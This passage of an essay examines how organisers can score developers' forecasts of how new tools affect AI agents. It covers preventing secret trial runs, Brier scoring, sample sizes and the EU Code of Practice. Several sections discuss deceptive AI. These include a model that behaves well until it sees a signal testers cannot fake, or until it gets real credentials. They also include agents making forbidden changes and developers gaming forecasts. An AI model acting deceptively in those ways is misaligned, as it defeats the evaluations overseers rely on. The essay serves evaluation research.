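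Both partial tests of a tool change also changed other parts of the scaffold, so neither shows how well a forecaster would predict the effect of the tools alone. Both measured success at tasks, and none of these forecasters has been tested on predicting harmful or forbidden actions when only the tools change.

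## Keeping the developer from trying the tool first, and scoring the forecast

When a test changes only an agent's tools, the developer can try the new tool before forecasting, because browsers and shells are well known and take minutes to attach. Most prediction evaluations avoid this problem, since an organiser who tests on new tasks can keep them secret. If a developer forecasts that its coding agent will fix 70% of bugs with a shell, the figure may come from understanding the agent or from 50 runs the night before.

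Those 50 runs would give a very accurate forecast. The standard error of a rate near 50%, measured over *n* runs, is √(0.25/*n*), or 7 percentage points for 50 runs. The average of other models, the most accurate method in *Strangers to Themselves*, was off by 18 points. A developer who cheats a little will therefore usually beat one who uses the best method available. Trying out a tool on a sealed machine is sensible engineering, but a measurement presented as a forecast doesn't show the organiser how well the developer can predict an agent's behaviour with tools that nobody can try first.

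Rearranged, the same formula gives the number of trial runs that would be about as accurate as a forecast. For an outcome with rate *p* and a forecast with typical error *e*, that number is *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*<sup>2</sup>. At a rate of 50%, it is 25 for an error of 10 percentage points and fewer than ten for an error of 18. An organiser who can't prevent small trials could use them as an extra baseline, by giving a control group 25 runs with the tool and checking whether the forecaster predicts more accurately than the group does.

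### Ways to prevent advance testing

Chan would have the developer make its forecast in a monitored environment. This keeps the developer from running the tests that day, but it has had the model for months and may already have tested it with a shell. Someone would have to check its records for earlier tests. The EU's AI Office is considering a form of access that might allow this. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The Office hasn't decided whether this access should include logs of internal use, how long it should last or what the evaluators may publish. Such supervision would be expensive and intrusive, and it would miss any run the company didn't log.

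Another approach is to hide the test tasks from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements did little to keep outside evaluators' material private. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in which secure hardware kept the test prompts hidden from the company and the model's weights hidden from the evaluators. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation organisation AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way. A company can still attach any tool to its own copy of the model, however.

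Secret tasks still help, because testing on its own tasks can make a developer's forecasts too optimistic. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, models read the instructions and log of their own earlier runs and forecast their scores on hidden test cases. Although the prompt included a note that the hidden cases differed from the ones used in development, every model's forecasts were too high on average, by 13 points (Beam 1.0) to 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). A developer who had secretly tried the shell on its own bugs could make a similar mistake about the organiser's bugs. The score would then mostly reflect how well the developer generalises to new tasks, whereas the organiser wanted to know about new tools.

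The organiser can also collect the forecasts before disclosing which tools it will use. For example, the developer could forecast the effects of 200 possible changes, and the organiser could then draw twenty of them and run only those. To try every change fifty times in secret, the developer would need 10,000 runs. Alternatively, the developer could submit a program that turns any tool description into a probability, and the organiser could apply it to tools that the developer has never seen. Either way, the developer seals its forecasts, for instance by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The organiser should also fix its analysis plan before reading any forecast, as *OWE-Bench* did, so that it can't choose the analysis that gives the most striking result. Asking for 200 forecasts does make them worse, since nobody can think as carefully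 about 200 changes as about twenty.

If the organiser invents a tool for the test, such as one that lends the agent a colleague's access rights for ten minutes, nobody can have tried it beforehand. However, the organiser has to build and debug the tool, and the results will be less informative about browsers and shells, which models have probably practised with in training. Once the forecaster has read the tool's description, the developer can also have a language model simulate the tool, as in ToolEmu, and run its agent with the simulation the same afternoon. Invented tools therefore work best when the forecaster has little time or no access to the model.

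Limits on computing power make trials less accurate without banning them. If the developer may run the agent only 100 times for twenty changes, it has five runs for each, and a standard error of about 22 percentage points. But some legitimate forecasting methods also need runs, including Levy and colleagues' trained forecasters and Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations, so a tight limit would exclude both and leave little besides educated guesses.

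Finally, the organiser can withhold part of the tool's description, which makes the tool harder to imitate but can ruin the test. Suppose the description is only "a tool for working with files", and the tool is equally likely to be a shell, with which the agent fixes 80% of bugs, or a file viewer, with which it fixes 40%. One forecaster understands the agent perfectly, while another knows only that agents like it fix 60% of bugs on average with such tools. Neither can tell which tool it is, so both forecast 60% and receive the same score. With a full description, the first would forecast 80% for the shell or 40% for the file viewer and score much better than the second.

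Even small details can matter: in PropensityBench, just renaming a dangerous tool changed how often agents used it. It is safer to withhold the tasks from the developer, or to withhold the choice of tools until the forecasts are submitted.

### A complete test with twenty changes

Suppose an organiser publishes the coding agent's results with its old tools and full descriptions of 200 possible changes. The developer then has a week, without access to the model, to submit a sealed probability for each outcome. The organiser then draws four changes of each of five kinds and runs the agent 400 times with each change, on secret tasks, keeping everything else fixed. The organiser also runs several other models with the same changes and averages their results.

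For most changes, the outcome being forecast is that the agent fixes the bug. For wider permissions, it is that the agent makes a change its instructions forbid. The table gives the forecasts and results in percent. All four changes of each kind have the same figures, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Kind of change (four of each) | Outcome | "No change" | Average of other models | Developer's forecast | Result |
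|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information, such as web search | Fixes the bug | 50 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| New way to act, such as a shell | Fixes the bug | 50 | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Wider permission, such as deleting files | Makes a forbidden change | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Removed tool, such as file search | Fixes the bug | 50 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Unneeded tool, such as a calendar | Fixes the bug | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

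The Brier score for a single run is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 75% scores 0.0625 if the agent fixes the bug and 0.5625 if it fails, so lower scores are better. If the event happens at rate *r*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

(*p* − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term is the error in the forecast rate. The second comes from chance in individual runs and is the same for every forecaster.

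| Average over the twenty changes | "No change" | Average of other models | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the rate | 0.0260 | 0.0080 | 0.0035 |
| Chance in individual runs | 0.1940 | 0.1940 | 0.1940 |
| **Brier score** | **0.2200** | **0.2020** | **0.1975** |

A forecaster's skill is 1 minus the ratio of its score to the baseline's score. The developer's skill is 10% against "no change" and 2% against the average of other models. Even a perfect forecast of every rate would reach only 12% against "no change", because most of every score comes from chance. If skill is calculated from only the squared errors in the rates, the developer's is 87% against "no change" and 56% against the average of other models. An organiser has to say which version it reports, because the two give very different results for the same forecasts.

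The developer's lead over the other models could also be luck. If the twenty changes were independent, the lead would be about four standard errors. But if the four changes of each kind are as alike as in the table, there are only five separate comparisons, and the lead is 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in seven. Testing twenty widely different changes is better than testing five kinds of change with four near-identical versions of each.

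The number of runs depends on what the organiser wants to detect. Suppose it wants to find out whether a tool has moved a success rate of around 50% by 10 points. With *n* independent runs in each condition, the variance of the difference between the two measured rates is about 2 × 0.25/*n*. By the usual standards, the organiser should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The true difference must then be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

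*n* = 2.80<sup>2</sup> × 0.5 / 0.10<sup>2</sup> ≈ 390.

Testing twenty changes against one shared set of runs with the old tools takes 21 × 390 = 8,190 runs. Detecting a change of 5 points would take four times as many. Pairing the runs reduces the number needed, perhaps to 230 per condition if it helps as much as it did in Gurram's experiment. But if the organiser wants to generalise to other tasks, ten runs on each of 39 tasks give less information than 390 independent runs, because runs on the same task tend to end the same way.

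An organiser who only wants to know which forecaster is better can test more tool or permission changes with fewer runs each, because random error in the measured rates adds the same amount, on average, to every forecaster's squared error. Measuring rare harms takes many runs whatever the purpose. If the agent makes no forbidden change in 300 runs, the organiser can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%.

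### When some errors cost more than others

The Brier score penalises a forecast that is 20 points too low as much as one that is 20 points too high. Chan points out that underestimating a model's capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them, because a developer may then release a dangerous model. A regulator could penalise underestimates more heavily, but developers would then exaggerate capabilities in their forecasts.

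One can calculate by how much. Suppose a developer believes with probability *q* that a shell will give its agent some dangerous capability, and reports *p*. Its expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup> = (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) cites Brier's 1950 paper and a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery for the use of such rules in forecasting. Now suppose the regulator triples the penalty whenever the agent turns out to have the capability. The developer's best report becomes

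*p* = 3*q* / (1 + 2*q*).

A developer who believes 20% will report 43%, and one who believes 50% will report 75%.

The regulator can avoid this by keeping the proper score and considering how bad each kind of error would be when it decides whether to restrict an agent. If missing the capability would be nine times as bad as restricting a harmless agent, the regulator should restrict any agent with a forecast above 1/(1 + 9) = 10%.

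A proper rule can't remove incentives outside the score. A developer that believes the probability is 20% but reports 5% escapes the restriction, and expects its Brier score to worsen by only 0.15<sup>2</sup> = 0.0225. If the release is worth millions, the score alone won't keep the developer honest. Chan suggests judging the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the number, and looking for consistent overestimates across several evaluations. A regulator could similarly look for consistent underestimates. The reasoning also matters because a proper rule rewards accuracy equally whether it comes from insight or from secret trial runs.

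### Ordinary cases and dangerous ones

Even an honest forecaster with a good score may be unprepared for the cases that matter most. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger wrote that the important forecasts concern situations nobody can test, such as whether a model would turn against its developers once it could succeed. A model might behave well until it sees something testers can't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. Hubinger saw no clear reason why skill at predicting ordinary cases should carry over to these. A developer could also predict a model's behaviour without understanding it, by training a similar model, which they needn't understand either, and watching what it does. For tools, the developer could do the same by giving the shell to last year's model first.

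Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disagreed with Hubinger in a 2023 exchange. Turner had proposed requiring developers of powerful models to predict, without running the model, the probability it would give to each possible next word on prompts supplied by the government. They could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well. Turner expected that making such precise predictions over many varied prompts would require modelling the mechanisms inside the network, and that this knowledge would be somewhat useful in dangerous cases.

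Hubinger answered with the example of a deceptive superintelligence that imitates web text while it waits for a chance to act. Anyone with a good model of web text could predict its behavior accurately until that chance came. Turner replied that the proposal was meant for the models developers would encounter as they trained gradually larger ones and predicted each in turn. But Turner conceded that passing the test would not be enough to call a model safe, and came to see it as one evaluation among many. In March 2024 Turner withdrew the proposal, no longer believing in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might pretend to share its developers' aims.

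Turner's defence doesn't help forecasts about tools much, because it depends on extremely precise predictions. A forecast that an agent will fix 75% of bugs with a shell is very coarse, and Ge and colleagues predicted success rates well without knowing anything about the models' internal mechanisms. Hubinger's objection applies to some tool forecasts more than others. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger explains that behavioural tests are likely to be fine for capabilities but not for alignment. A model would struggle to hide an ability while developers trained it directly on the task, but could easily act as if it shared their aims. A forecast of how many bugs an agent will fix is therefore more reliable than a forecast that it won't abuse a payment tool.

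Hubinger also argued that tests of understanding should measure the worst case, not the average. If one of the four wider permissions in the twenty-change test had led to forbidden changes in 40% of runs instead of 10%, the developer's average squared error would have risen to 0.0080, the other models' to 0.0095 and that of "no change" to 0.0335. The developer would still have beaten both baselines despite a 30-point error on the most dangerous question. The organiser should therefore publish the largest error as well as the average.

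A developer can make tests more like the dangerous cases without giving the agent dangerous access. The coding agent could first get a shell on a copy of the company's files, then a simulated network, and then what look like passwords to the live servers. At each step, the developer forecasts how often the agent will attempt something forbidden, and the software records and blocks every attempt. If the forecasts are off by 3 percentage points, then 6, then 15, the developer has good reason to distrust its forecast for the real passwords. If the errors stay small, they are some evidence of the carry-over that Hubinger doubted. But the step from simulated passwords to real ones is still untested, and a model that can tell the difference could behave well until it gets the real ones.

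### Running more evaluations instead

Chan wondered whether developers might do just as well by running more evaluations without forecasting anything. A developer whose agent behaves safely in a wide range of tests may be justified in trusting it, even if some of the results were surprising.

For existing tools, the developer can largely rely on testing. If there are ten optional tools, it can draw 300 combinations at random from those that users choose and run the agent once with each on a typical task. Testing all 1,024 possible combinations at 390 runs each would take about 400,000 runs. If nothing goes wrong in the 300 runs, the developer can be 95% confident that something would go wrong in fewer than about 1% of such runs, even without understanding the agent.

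Random sampling can't cover a tool released next year. The developer has to extrapolate to it, and its record of forecasts is the best evidence of how well it extrapolates. Suppose two developers get equally safe results in twenty tests, but one predicted them and the other was surprised by half. The second has less reason to think that the next tool will be safe too. Writing down forecasts first adds little work, since the organiser has to run the tests anyway.

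Forecasts can also save time on evaluations, so that a developer can run more of them. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that predicted how well candidate solutions to machine-learning tasks would work at points where another agent would have run them. On five scientific tasks, it was about six times as fast as the other agent on average, and its results were slightly better. A developer could similarly run tests only for the sets of tools on which forecasters disagree. The savings may be smaller with unfamiliar tools, since Shi and colleagues saved only about 18% of steps when an agent's scaffold was new.

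Chan's other worry was that forecasting accuracy might vary little between developers or models. If so, one good study would establish how far to trust such forecasts, and repeating the test for every release would waste effort. Nobody has enough results from tool changes to know whether accuracy varies this little.

### What the EU code asks for

EU regulators can now run tests like these. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, request technical documentation from their makers, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *Recital 110* of the AI Act lists a model's "access to tools" among the influences on systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

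In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has companies run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, and lets them define those points by the model's affordances. A company could therefore schedule an evaluation for the first time its model gets a shell. The chapter counts access to other AI systems as access to tools, and treats copies of a model with different tools as versions of the same model. Companies must also update the risk report before they bring a deliberate change of tools to market.

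The chapter allows scored forecasts but doesn't require them. A company has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument that the risks are acceptable would no longer hold, and a new tool is an obvious candidate. It also has to set a safety margin based on factors including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which scored forecasts of earlier tool changes would provide. A company that had underestimated forbidden actions by 10 points on average would need a wider margin than one that had been off by 2. The glossary mentions sample size and statistical power as ways to show that results are sound, but sets no minimum for either.

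According to the European Commission, the chapter applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. A software company that buys access to such a model and adds its own shell has no duties under the chapter. The model's maker is supposed to consider such uses as far as it can reasonably foresee them, so it has to forecast the effects of tools that other companies will choose.
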